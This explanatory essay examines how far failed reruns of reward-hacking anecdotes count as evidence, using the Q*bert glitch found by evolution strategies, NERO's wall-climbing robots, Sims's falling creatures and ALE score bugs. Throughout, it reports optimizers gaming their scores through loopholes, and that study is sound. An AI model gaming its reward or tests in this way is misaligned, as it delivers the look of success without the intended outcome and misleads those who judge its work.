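# What a failed rerun of a well-known reward-hacking story does and does not show

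## What is a reward-hacking anecdote, and what does it mean to rerun one?

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when a program that searches for high-scoring behaviour finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the paper's cases, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down.

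Writers on AI safety cite stories like this one as evidence that a search process will find the gaps in its instructions. Occasionally someone tries to reproduce what happened in one of these stories and fails. What that failure means depends on what the story claimed and what the rerun could have tested.

### An invented case

Suppose a company wants a program to control a cart that carries parcels from shelves to a truck. Its engineers build a simulated warehouse with forty parcels. Each trial lasts ten simulated minutes, and a scanner at the loading door adds one point whenever a parcel passes. The engineers use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a hundred random control programs, runs each one in the warehouse, copies the best scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for a few hundred generations.

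An optimizer is any procedure that searches for behaviour with a high score, such as the evolutionary algorithm in this story or reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. The environment is whatever the optimizer tries behaviour out in and gets its scores from. In this story it is the simulated warehouse, but it can also be a game, a piece of hardware or a suite of software tests.

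The engineers want the cart to load all forty parcels, which would earn 40 points. But their scanner counts parcels in both directions. This is a loophole, and it exists from the day they write the scanner code, even if no search ever finds it. A cart that carries one parcel back and forth through the door, crossing every five seconds, earns 120 points and leaves the truck empty. This behaviour is an exploit, and if the optimizer finds it, that is reward hacking.

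Whether a run ends in shuttling is partly chance. A single number, the seed, fixes all the random choices in a run, so different seeds give different runs of the same experiment. If the engineers try twenty seeds and three runs end in shuttling, they would estimate the discovery rate, the share of independent search runs that find a given exploit, at 15 per cent. At that rate, someone who tries one new seed has roughly an 85 per cent chance of not seeing the exploit.

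A year later, one of the engineers says at a conference that they asked an AI to load a truck and it learned to carry one box back and forth forever. This is an anecdote, a short account of one case of reward hacking that people usually cite without the experimental record. The story is true, but it leaves out the seventeen uneventful runs and which version of the scanner code was in use.

### Where the stories come from

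Real anecdotes lose their records in much the same way. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe how this happens in their own field, where researchers run evolutionary processes on computers. Researchers tend to treat an exploit as an obstacle to the experiment they meant to do, so they fix the bug, change the set-up and move on. The story survives as talk between colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues call "prone to error and outright loss".

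They wrote their paper to put the stories on record. The organizers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand, which is an advantage over hearsay. The abstract also describes the collection as fact-checked. But the description of how it was compiled covers the call and the selection and doesn't mention anyone rerunning the experiments, so "fact-checked" probably means that the people who were there vouched for the accounts.

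Not all 32 are cases of reward hacking, either. Lehman and colleagues sort them into four groups. Two are mostly about pleasant surprises: solutions that were better than the experimenters expected, and solutions that resemble biology. The loopholes are mainly in the other two groups, which cover badly chosen scores and software or hardware bugs, including one in the Atari game Q\*bert.

The other main collection is a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published in April 2018 with 30 entries. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples two years later, and AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* puts the figure at over 70. She rates the evidence for specification gaming as strong, partly because of that number.

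Anyone can submit an entry through a form. An entry typically has a sentence or two of description, the names of the people responsible and a link to an original source. The standard for sources is loose. Many entries link to research papers, but the one about a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, where it had no bumper sensors, links to a tweet, and another links to a comment on the forum Hacker News. Krakovna checks whether a submission fits the definition of specification gaming and sometimes shortens the summary. When the list had reached about 50 entries, she had spent around ten hours on it, which was too little time to check the experiments, and she never claimed to have checked them.

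The two collections also overlap. More than a dozen of the spreadsheet's entries come from Lehman and colleagues, so a story that appears in both has only one original source.

### Four claims in one story

One reward-hacking anecdote comes from the video game NERO, in which players train simulated robots that evolve as the game goes on. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots "consistently evolved" a wiggle that took them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and that the team had to remove the loophole. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reduces the story to half a clause about simulated robots "wiggling" up walls.

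A reader of that half-clause takes in four separate claims, probably without noticing.

1. The loophole existed. Some version of the Torque engine let a robot climb a vertical wall.
2. An optimizer found it at least once, with no person steering it there.
3. The optimizer finds it at some discovery rate, which might be anywhere from nearly never to nearly always.
4. Optimizers in general do this sort of thing. Put more carefully, optimizers usually exploit a loophole that is within reach and that scores higher than the intended behaviour. From here on this is the general claim.

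The evidence for these claims is very uneven. There is often good evidence that the loophole existed, because the experimenters tracked down the cause. When Robert Feldt evolved a braking system for aircraft landing on a carrier in 1997, he got near-perfect scores suspiciously fast. It turned out that a force calculation was overflowing, so an enormous force sometimes registered as zero. Such a specific mechanism makes the loophole's existence hard to doubt.

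Lehman and colleagues use only adverbs to describe how often runs found the exploit, if they describe it at all. The NERO robots "consistently" climbed walls. Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that jumped, but "occasionally" got a tall, motionless tower because he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. "Occasionally" could mean one run in five or one in two hundred, and readers should react very differently to a failed rerun depending on which it was.

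No single anecdote could establish the general claim, and both collections consist of cases where an exploit did turn up. Whether a loophole is "within reach" also depends on the optimizer. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted.

### Three ways to run it again

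A rerun is any attempt to make the reported exploit appear again. There are three kinds, and people often use the same word for all of them.

A replay feeds the recorded actions or the saved control program back into the environment, without a new search. In the warehouse case, this means loading the old shuttling program and watching the points counter. A repeat runs the original search code again in the original environment, with the old seed or new ones. A reconstruction is a new implementation built from a published or remembered description, and it may replace the optimizer, the environment or both.

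| Claim | Replay | Repeat | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loophole existed | Tests it directly, if the environment is the original version | Confirms it if the search finds the exploit | Confirms it only for the environment used |
| An optimizer found it once | Supports it, if the recording has a trustworthy origin | Tests it, with the original seed and settings | Makes it more plausible at best |
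| It has some discovery rate | Cannot test it | Measures it, given enough new seeds | Measures the rate of the new set-up |
| Optimizers in general do this | Cannot test it | Adds little, since the case is the same | Adds one case, with a different optimizer or environment |

A replay takes the least effort of the three and gives the most decisive evidence about the loophole. If it succeeds, it shows that the behaviour works, but not that a search produced it, because a shuttling program written by hand would earn the same 120 points. Establishing that a search produced the program still requires the file's history.

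Whether a reconstruction reproduces a reward hack depends a lot on where the loophole was. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed, scoring them by their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds, and got tall rigid bodies that fell over. The loophole was in the score, so anyone who builds a new simulator from the description will include the loophole too, since tall things topple wherever there is gravity. Krcah's experiments come close to showing this. On a different simulation platform, and with a revised score for jumping, he got creatures on long poles that tipped over and somersaulted. The NERO loophole was a bug in one company's game engine. A careful reconstruction in another engine would reproduce the walls, the robots and the scoring, but there would be no reason to expect the bug.

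### What a rerun fails at

All of this makes "the rerun failed" an incomplete claim. Nosek and Errington (2020) explain why in *What is replication?*, part of a debate about experiments in psychology and biology. They reject the usual idea that replicating a study means repeating its procedure and seeing whether the finding recurs. They argue that no procedure can be repeated exactly, so somebody has to say which differences matter, and that takes a theory about the claim. On their definition, a study replicates an earlier one only if any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, with agreement raising confidence in it and disagreement lowering it.

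They suggest that researchers ask whether a contrary result would lower their confidence in the claim. If it would not, the study tests how far the claim generalizes, and a failure shows at most that the claim has a limit.

If one new run of the warehouse search ends with a neatly loaded truck, we should be considerably less confident that the optimizer nearly always finds the exploit. But the run is almost no evidence against the claim that it found the exploit once. If the new warehouse has a scanner that counts in only one direction, the run isn't evidence against either claim, because the exploit was never available. Many reconstructions are likewise tests of generality that would have been impressive if they had succeeded but provide little evidence when they fail.

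Anyone rerunning an anecdote should choose the target before the run. Nosek and Errington warn that people who classify a study after seeing its outcome can dismiss an unwelcome failure as "not really a replication", or treat a welcome one as a decisive test. Reward-hacking stories have both admirers and detractors, so both mistakes are tempting. It also helps to plan a positive control, a check that the rerun reproduces some other known result of the original. If the old warehouse runs without shuttling usually loaded about 35 parcels and the new ones load six, something is wrong with the set-up, and the exploit's absence shows little.

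Advance planning doesn't remove every ambiguity. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who used frog hearts to show that nerves act by releasing a chemical. He and others later failed to get the result again. Nobody had listed the season as part of the method, and it took a long time for anyone to realize that he had first used winter frogs, whose hearts respond differently from those of summer frogs. Nosek and Errington say that when a repeat fails, the original may have been a false positive, the new study may have been a false negative, or the two may have differed in a condition that matters.

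For reward hacking, it is more useful to separate four explanations for a failed rerun because, unlike with a statistical effect, a single well-documented occurrence is enough to prove that an exploit can happen, however rarely it does.

A rerun may fail because the environment has changed, for example because somebody corrected the scanner. The original run may have been lucky, so that the exploit was real but few seeds lead to it. The story may be wrong because the people who told or retold it misdescribed what the optimizer did or why it scored. Or the rerun may have differed from the original in code, settings or search effort, and this kept the optimizer from finding a loophole that still exists.

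## What happened when people tried to repeat the Q*bert exploit?

In 2018, hobbyists tried to reproduce an exploit in the Atari 2600 version of Q\*bert, and several of these explanations came up. The first recorded attempt failed, and some people blamed the emulator. About four weeks later, another hobbyist reported success on a real console.

In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends when every cube has changed. The player also has to avoid enemies, including a purple spring called Coily, who chases the player.

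### How the search found the glitch

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) designed the experiments in *Back to Basics* to compare algorithms, not to find bugs. They tested whether a very simple evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm that dates from the 1970s, could match a more specialized one that OpenAI had used on Atari games.

Their agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers that took the screen image as input and chose a joystick action. In each step of the search, the algorithm made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to each and had each play one game. It then averaged the 50 best copies, giving more weight to those ranked higher, and used the result as the starting point for the next step. Under the paper's formula, the top copy gets about 8 per cent of the weight, four times its share in an equal split.

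This helps explain how a rare accident could come to dominate the search. Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* reports that the researchers told The Register the agent first had to learn to almost complete the first level, through many small improvements. They suspect that one noisy copy then hit the bug and scored far more than the other copies. They think this moved the average towards that copy, so more of the next copies hit the bug, and the process repeated.

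When the glitch works, the agent completes the first level but the game doesn't go on to the second. The platforms blink, the agent hops around seemingly at random, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best was around 24,000, and the game's own counter rolls over after 99,999. So anyone who reproduces the glitch on a television will see the counter roll over repeatedly and never reach a million.

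Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs for each setting. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors, which they call "5 hours" because it equals five hours on 800 processors. They also saved an earlier network from each run at roughly the one-hour mark. Each saved network then played 30 evaluation games (rollouts), which began with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, so that they didn't all start the same way. The average Q\*bert scores are below, with the three runs ranked separately in each column.

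| Rank | Simple strategy, 1 hour | Simple strategy, 5 hours | OpenAI's strategy, 1 hour | OpenAI's strategy, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Second | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Third | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

Only one of these averages is high enough to include points from the blinking-platform glitch. None of the three runs of the simple strategy had learned to use the glitch after one hour, so a team that stopped then would have missed it. The researchers' own implementation of OpenAI's strategy didn't learn to use it in five hours either.

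Scores on Q\*bert also varied a lot between set-ups that were supposed to be alike. OpenAI reported 147.5 points after an hour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm with help from OpenAI, and their three runs scored between 8 and 56 times as much. They say their version roughly matches OpenAI's results, which is fair for several other games but not for this one.

### Eight games out of thirty

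The average of 263,242 is misleading because the network probably never scored close to it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the network that had learned the glitch got a low score in 22 of its 30 rollouts. They don't say which row of their results this network belongs to, but it is clearly the best row. The standard deviation there, which measures how widely the 30 scores are spread, is 433,050, larger than the average.

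To see where such a spread comes from, suppose that the 8 successful games each scored H points and the other 22 each scored L. Then:

- average = L + (8/30) × (H − L)
- standard deviation = (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) ≈ 0.442 × (H − L)

For the standard deviation to be 433,050, H − L has to be about 979,000. Putting that into the first line gives an L of about 2,100 and an H of about 981,000. The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by 29 rather than 30, gives an L of about 6,500 and an H of about 969,000. Either way, eight scores near a million and 22 in the low thousands account for both published figures. Real scores would vary a little within each group, but this result fits well with the researchers' description of the successes as "close to 1 million".

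A failed replay is therefore what one should usually expect, even with the original trained network in the original software. Anyone who loaded that network and watched one game would have had about a 73 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. (How many games or new searches a convincing test needs is a separate calculation.)

Few readers of the story could have known this. Lehman and colleagues describe the glitch without mentioning the 22 unsuccessful games, and Alphr says that the AI learned to exploit the bug "every time it played". Anyone who believed that would take a single failure far too seriously. Some coverage, such as Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, correctly gives the figure of 22 in 30.

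### The first attempts by hand

The press first reported the story on 28 February 2018, and users of AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts, began to argue about it the same day. Several wanted to know whether a person could repeat the exploit on a real console, because the agent had played only in an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware on an ordinary computer.

One doubter, Atariboy, wrote in the thread *AI beats Qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018) that he found it hard to believe a program had triggered something no player had ever seen. He thought faulty emulation was more likely. He had seen similar oddities on a modern line of imitation Atari consoles, where a game of Battlezone once continued after he lost his last life, with his tank immune to damage.

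R.Cade reported the first recorded rerun on 1 March in a different thread, started by mckafka99 (2018). R.Cade tried to keep moving after completing the level, couldn't, and wondered whether the bug was in the researchers' emulator. Supergun, who had played the game heavily in its day, had never seen the bug either. Others suggested that R.Cade might have missed a condition, such as the joystick signalling opposite directions at once or the player being on the last life, as the agent was in the researchers' video.

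R.Cade's attempt was a weak test. He describes moving once the level was over, but doesn't mention first following the agent's route through the level. If the glitch depends on where Q\*bert and Coily are when the last cube changes colour, most such attempts will fail however good the emulator is. R.Cade only raised the emulator as a question, though, and he said he would try again.

The next day a user called FujiSkunk wrote that he had seen the glitch years earlier. He could never trigger it consistently, but it happened often enough to convince him that it was a bug in the game and not a random hardware fault. It seemed to require moving the joystick while the game added the end-of-level bonus, and he was fairly sure that Coily had to be on the board. Another user, Mr SQL, remembered seeing it once on real hardware but didn't know what he had done to trigger it.

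People reported these memories after watching a video of the glitch, so the accounts deserve some caution. FujiSkunk's is more useful than the other because it includes conditions that someone could test. If he is right, the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* was too quick to say that no human player was believed to have uncovered the agent's tricks. But he hadn't learned to use the glitch. He usually died before he could take advantage of it, and he doesn't think he ever noticed the extra points.

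### The missing pause

On 28 March a user called gsampson35 announced in mckafka99's thread that he had found it. He is evidently the Glen Sampson whom other enthusiasts credit with the discovery. A few days later he explained the method and pointed to a video of himself doing it on his console. He said the player follows the agent's pattern through the first level and, "when the level ends", has to "pause for a split second then move".

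According to Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT* page, a fan-made list of the game's tricks and bugs, copying the researchers' exact sequence of moves doesn't trigger the glitch on a real cartridge and console or in Stella, a widely used Atari emulator. Instead, a red Coily appears, the round on the empty pyramid ends, and the next round begins as normal. By the page's account, the player has to wait very briefly before making the first jump after completing the round to get the glitch.

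The Compendium also describes what a player can do during the glitch. Sampson had said that movement was limited to the bottom two rows, but according to the Compendium the player can climb higher by jumping while the current square is blue. Jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left returns the game to normal. If Q\*bert reaches the top, a black Coily appears, the graphics around the peak turn to garbage and the round resets. People seem to have spent a good deal of time inside the glitch to learn this, so it is hard to believe they were mistaken about its existence.

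Still, these are almost all hobbyists' records. The researchers later wrote that the glitch had appeared on the original console too and linked to a video, but they didn't say who made the video, so it may be Sampson's. Nobody in the threads counted how many attempts failed or succeeded. The Compendium isn't a fully independent check on Sampson either, because it lists him as a contributor to this entry, along with Scott Stilphen and the three researchers. The evidence is good enough to show that the loophole exists on the console, mainly because there are videos and anyone with a cartridge can try it, but the evidence for exactly what triggers it is much weaker.

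A rerun could plausibly miss the timing, because a list of moves doesn't include the gaps between them. The researchers' results fit this explanation. Their 22 low-scoring games used the same network as the 8 high-scoring ones and differed only in the starting conditions. But a different start also changes what the network sees and therefore which moves it makes, so some of those games may have gone wrong long before the level ended. The results suggest that the glitch is sensitive to small changes, but they don't isolate the effect of the pause.

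The researchers told The Register that they didn't know the precise trigger, but they made a good guess that the bug might appear only if the agent did something that looked like poor play, such as wasting time. In that case, they said, it would be extremely hard to discover with standard reinforcement learning, which tends to learn strategies that bring quick rewards.

In July 2020 a user called ChildOfCv went through the game's code and posted a possible cause in LS650's thread. The game stores the end-of-level bonus timer in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions, one for each row an enemy can occupy. An older bug sometimes makes Coily move twice in a row. If that happens just as the level ends, with Coily right above Q\*bert near the bottom of the pyramid, Coily could land in a row that doesn't exist. The game would then keep overwriting the bonus timer with his position,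 so the timer would never reach zero and the level would never end.

This would explain why Coily has to be on the board, as FujiSkunk remembered. It might also explain the pause, since Coily chooses his direction by where Q\*bert is at that moment, and a player who jumps away too soon could send Coily somewhere harmless. ChildOfCv doesn't make that connection, and he calls the whole account "just a theory". He hadn't reproduced the glitch on a system that would let him watch the memory, and he asked whether anyone had a saved state from a game where it was happening.

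These people only replayed the agent's behaviour by hand. None of them reran the search, so we still don't know how often it finds the exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues put their code online, so someone could rerun it, but a single training run takes about 4,000 processor-hours, which is a lot for a hobbyist.

### Does the second exploit cost a life?

The same search found a second way to score points in Q\*bert, and the published accounts of it disagree. The agent stops trying to complete the level and waits until Coily is right next to it. It then jumps off the pyramid, Coily follows, and the agent collects the points for killing him. It repeats this over and over.

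Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote in February 2018 that the agent loses a life each time it jumps, but that the kill earns enough points for an extra life. The BBC and Knight repeated this explanation. Lehman and colleagues say that, for some reason, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, and that this bug was already known. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored that paper, so the second version is probably a correction made after they looked again.

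The hobbyists' evidence supports the correction. FujiSkunk described nearly the same trick and said that it works every time and that the death doesn't count against the player. Atari Compendium lists an older version, which it credits to Tom E. Swingle, in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind and doesn't lose a life. The agent found a close variant of this known trick, starting from the left-hand block just below the top and jumping off to the left.

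The disagreement matters because an agent that loses a life and earns it back is using the scoring rules more or less as the game's designers wrote them, while an agent whose death doesn't register is using a programming error.

The correction would also affect a rerun. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each game continue after the agent died so that it could learn strategies that span several lives. If someone rebuilt the experiment but ended every game at the first lost life, the luring trick as originally described would end the game after one kill, and the search would be unlikely to keep it. On the corrected account, the life counter never drops, so the trick would still work. Someone who tried the trick by hand, expecting to see a life disappear and come back, might also wrongly conclude that they had failed to reproduce it.

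### Stopping at the first failure

On 1 March 2018, there was a persuasive case that the blinking platforms came from a faulty emulator. Someone had tried to reproduce the glitch and failed, and experienced players had never seen it. The BBC quoted Warren Davis, one of the original game's creators, as saying that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and that he didn't think it would occur in the arcade version.

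But Davis was talking about a different program. The Atari 2600 version was a port, with separate code for different hardware, and he said he wasn't familiar with it. Knight also reports this caveat. A bug can easily exist in a port and not in the original, so Davis's remark isn't evidence against the exploit.

Some people seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion. A commenter on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* wrote that the researchers had used a "bad port" and that the glitch was absent from "the real version". This agrees with Davis and may well be right if "the real version" means the arcade game, but Sampson's video contradicts it if the phrase means the cartridge that people played at home.

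A more careful observer could have gone wrong too. Suppose this person had copied the agent's exact moves, first on a console and then in Stella, and failed to trigger the glitch both times. Because the moves still complete the first level, the set-up would have seemed to be working, and the two failures would have looked like strong evidence that the glitch existed only in the researchers' software. Both failures would have had the same cause, a pause that wasn't in the list of moves.

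Even a faulty emulator wouldn't have made the story false. The search ran inside that emulator and got its scores from it, so the agent would still have exploited a loophole in its environment. Failing to reproduce the exploit on a console could at most have shown that the bug wasn't in the cartridge.

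## Could the loophole have been closed since?

Nobody can patch a Q\*bert cartridge, so the hobbyists of 2018 were at least testing the game that people had played at home for decades. Most environments are less stable. Experimenters fix loopholes when they find them, other people update the software that an experiment ran on, and manufacturers stop making the hardware. After any of these changes, a search may fail to find an exploit because the exploit no longer exists.

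### Experimenters fix what they find

Lehman and colleagues report a fix for most of the exploits in their collection. So the version of an environment that survives, because someone published it or kept using it, will often be the fixed one.

Karl Sims fixed at least three loopholes while evolving his virtual creatures. Tall creatures could score well for speed by falling over, so he gave each creature time to topple and settle before the simulator began to reward movement. A rerun that faithfully copies his final method includes this settling period and therefore probably won't produce creatures that win by falling.

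Another loophole was in the physics. Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which calculates movement in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This introduces a small error every time, and some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. A weight on a spring shows why fast twitching helped. If the weight swings with angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second), the basic Euler method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² in each step of length Δt. With steps of a hundredth of a second, one swing per second adds about 0.4 per cent per step, while ten swings per second add about 39 per cent. A reconstruction with shorter steps or a better method would reduce or remove this gain, even if the programmer didn't know about the twitching creatures.

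Sims also found a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it touched the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Once he had patched these exploits, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

The NERO team closed the wall-climbing loophole before releasing the game in 2005, so playing the released game doesn't test the story. A test would need a development version that still had the bug. Lehman and colleagues don't say which version of the Torque engine the team used, or whether the team repaired the engine or worked around the bug in their own game.

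The anecdote about Feldt's aircraft brakes describes no fix, but a reconstruction could still lack the loophole just because it uses a different number type. Fixed-size whole numbers can overflow to zero, as the force did in his simulator. Standard floating-point numbers, which most simulators use today, normally overflow to infinity instead, and an infinite force on the pilot should earn a terrible score. The anecdote's heading mentions floating point, but the description fits whole numbers better.

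Fixing one loophole may also leave others open. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this, but the next search found low-energy results that broke a different physical law. Anyone who reran the search on the patched model would fail to reproduce the first exploit but might well see the second.

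In an experiment with digital organisms, Charles Ofria needed several fixes to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He first tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms then evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs, so Ofria changed those inputs to match the normal environment. Next, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that speed up replication only some of the time, which let some of them pass the test by chance. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. A rerun of this experiment could show either exploit or neither, depending on which fixes it includes.

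### Other people change the software

Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a library that passes the screen and the score to the learning program. They add their own code around it, which determines, for example, when a game counts as over. An exploit can depend on the library or on the added code.

One ALE bug affects high scores. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that when the score in Asterix reaches one million, the counter rolls over and the emulator sends the agent a reward of minus one million. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, but its recorded score kept dropping to a value between zero and a million. They found the same bug in Video Pinball and Defender. The bug takes points away from the agent, so it isn't a loophole, but it can mislead anyone who judges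 a rerun by its score, because a weaker agent may finish with a higher one.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, ran into the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge and patched it. Their best agents then averaged over 1.7 million points, a score the unpatched version couldn't have recorded. They describe the patch as a change for their own experiments, so someone comparing only the official releases of ALE might miss it.

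They also had to work around a bug that stops an agent on its last life from moving to the next level. One version of their agent kept reaching that point with no spare lives, because it had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. They avoided the bug by ending each game at the first death. That also removed the benefit of sacrificing a life, so a rerun with their final settings wouldn't show the habit that had led to those settings.

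The most deliberate change was meant to counter memorization. ALE is deterministic: the same actions always produce the same game, so a program could score highly by memorizing a list of button presses. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, Marlos Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" in 2018 to address this. At each step, the emulator has a set chance, usually 25 per cent, of ignoring the agent's action and repeating the previous one. This drastically lowered the scores of an algorithm that relied on determinism, without hurting algorithms that had learned more robust ways to play.

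Sticky actions could also hide an exploit that needs exact timing. If a fixed sequence of actions needs ten changes, each on exactly the right step, all ten succeed with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. An exploit worth a million points would still average about 56,000 at that rate, but a search would find it much less often. A trained network may do better than a fixed sequence, because it can react when a change comes late. The Q\*bert glitch seems to need a well-timed pause, so sticky actions might hide it.

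Ecoffet and colleagues' scores are weak evidence of this. The first phase of their search ran without sticky actions and averaged 999,975 points on Q\*bert, while the best earlier result they list with sticky actions is 26,172, but these figures come from different algorithms. Seven other games also ended within 4,000 points of a million in the first phase, which looks more like an effect of the rollover than of blinking platforms.

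Routine differences between versions can change results. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, one attempt to reproduce a Breakout score failed because the available actions differed between versions of the library. They also retested Rainbow, then a leading algorithm, with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal when the agent lost a life. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human world record scores 100, Rainbow's median fell from 4.20 to 2.61. That drop is almost as large as Rainbow's improvement over DQN, a well-known earlier algorithm, when both trained under the same conditions.

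Sometimes people change an environment in ways they don't intend. Lehman and colleagues report that David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen modified the simulator of a robot arm in 1996, and evolution then took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor no longer worked. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. A list of intended changes would not have included the broken motor. Moriarty and Miikkulainen noticed it because they knew how long evolution had taken before, and a positive control provides the same sort of comparison.

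### The hardware disappears

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) described a search that tested every candidate circuit on a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections can be reset by software. Thompson wanted a circuit that gave one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It could use 100 of the chip's cells, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought this was impossible, because each cell reacts tens of thousands of times faster than the tones repeat.

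The search ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks and produced a circuit that appeared to work perfectly. Only 32 of the cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Thompson suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart, and he got one, so the result was an unexpected solution rather than a cheat. The case is still useful here because it shows how closely a result can depend on the physical environment of the search.

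The circuit depended on its exact temperature and chip less than people tend to claim. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the lab's specific temperature conditions and exploited the peculiarities of one chip. In Thompson's measurements, it worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. He doubted that the circuit would work on another chip of the same model, but in this paper he tested only a different region of the same chip. There the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. A change in the environment can therefore spoil a replay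 without preventing a new search from succeeding.

Repeating the search on the original type of chip is now difficult. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that Xilinx discontinued the series soon after Thompson's best-known results. The chips' configuration format was public, so researchers could change a circuit bit by bit, but manufacturers then moved to encrypted formats. Whitley and colleagues could return to this kind of experiment because other engineers had reverse-engineered a different chip, the Lattice iCE40.

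They first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four iCE40 chips of the same model. Its frequency varied between chips from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent, which supports Thompson's doubts about moving a circuit from one chip to another. They then evolved two circuits. One produced large swings in voltage and mainly showed that the method worked on modern hardware. The other was a pulse oscillator, scored with the formula Thompson used in a 1995 experiment. It reached the maximum score, although its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

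Neither circuit distinguishes two tones, so this work revived Thompson's method and one of his earlier tasks without testing his most famous result. A failed attempt to evolve a tone discriminator would have been hard to explain, because the search used a strip of 6 by 16 cells instead of Thompson's 10-by-10 square, each cell could connect to eight neighbours instead of four, and signals couldn't pass through a cell unprocessed, which they could on Thompson's chip.

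### Trying the exploit in both versions

The best way to check whether someone has closed a loophole is to trigger the exploit in the old and new versions without running a search. In the warehouse case, this means replaying the saved shuttling program in both simulators. If nobody saved the program, someone can often write a substitute. A tall, rigid block is enough to test for Sims's falling loophole, as is one enormous force for Feldt's overflow.

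| Old version | New version | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit works | Exploit works | The loophole is still open, so the new search failed for some other reason |
| Exploit works | Exploit fails | A change closed the loophole, so the failed search is no evidence against the story |
| Exploit fails | Exploit works | The trigger is unreliable, or a change opened the loophole |
| Exploit fails | Exploit fails | The trigger is incomplete, the old version isn't the original one, or the loophole never existed |

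To get a clear answer, anyone replaying recorded actions should turn off sticky actions, since random repeats can make the replay fail even when the loophole is still there. They should also try several times with small changes in timing, in case the recipe leaves out something like the pause in Q\*bert.

If the exploit works only in the old version, the next step is to read the change log for the versions in between. The log may omit local patches like Ecoffet and colleagues' and accidents like the disabled motor. If no entry explains the difference, the change can be found by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain it and repeating. With 64 successive changes, this takes six tests.

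### Does a patch support the story?

A dated patch that describes the bug is good evidence that the loophole existed. Programmers rarely write code to prevent something that has never caused trouble, and they usually record fixes for colleagues, not to support a story. Someone who finds such a patch after a failed rerun should therefore be more confident in the anecdote than they were before the rerun.

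However, the patch may not show that an optimizer found the loophole, since a programmer could have discovered the same bug by playing the game or reading the code. The record would support that part of the story only if it mentioned the optimizer's search or included a saved run.

The argument is much weaker when the patch is known only from the anecdote. Lehman and colleagues mention fixes in their accounts of NERO and Sims's work but give no dates, version numbers or code. The exploit and the patch then rest on the same testimony, and someone who misremembered one could easily misremember the other. A claim that the team fixed the bug also provides a ready explanation for why nobody can see the exploit now, even if the story is false.

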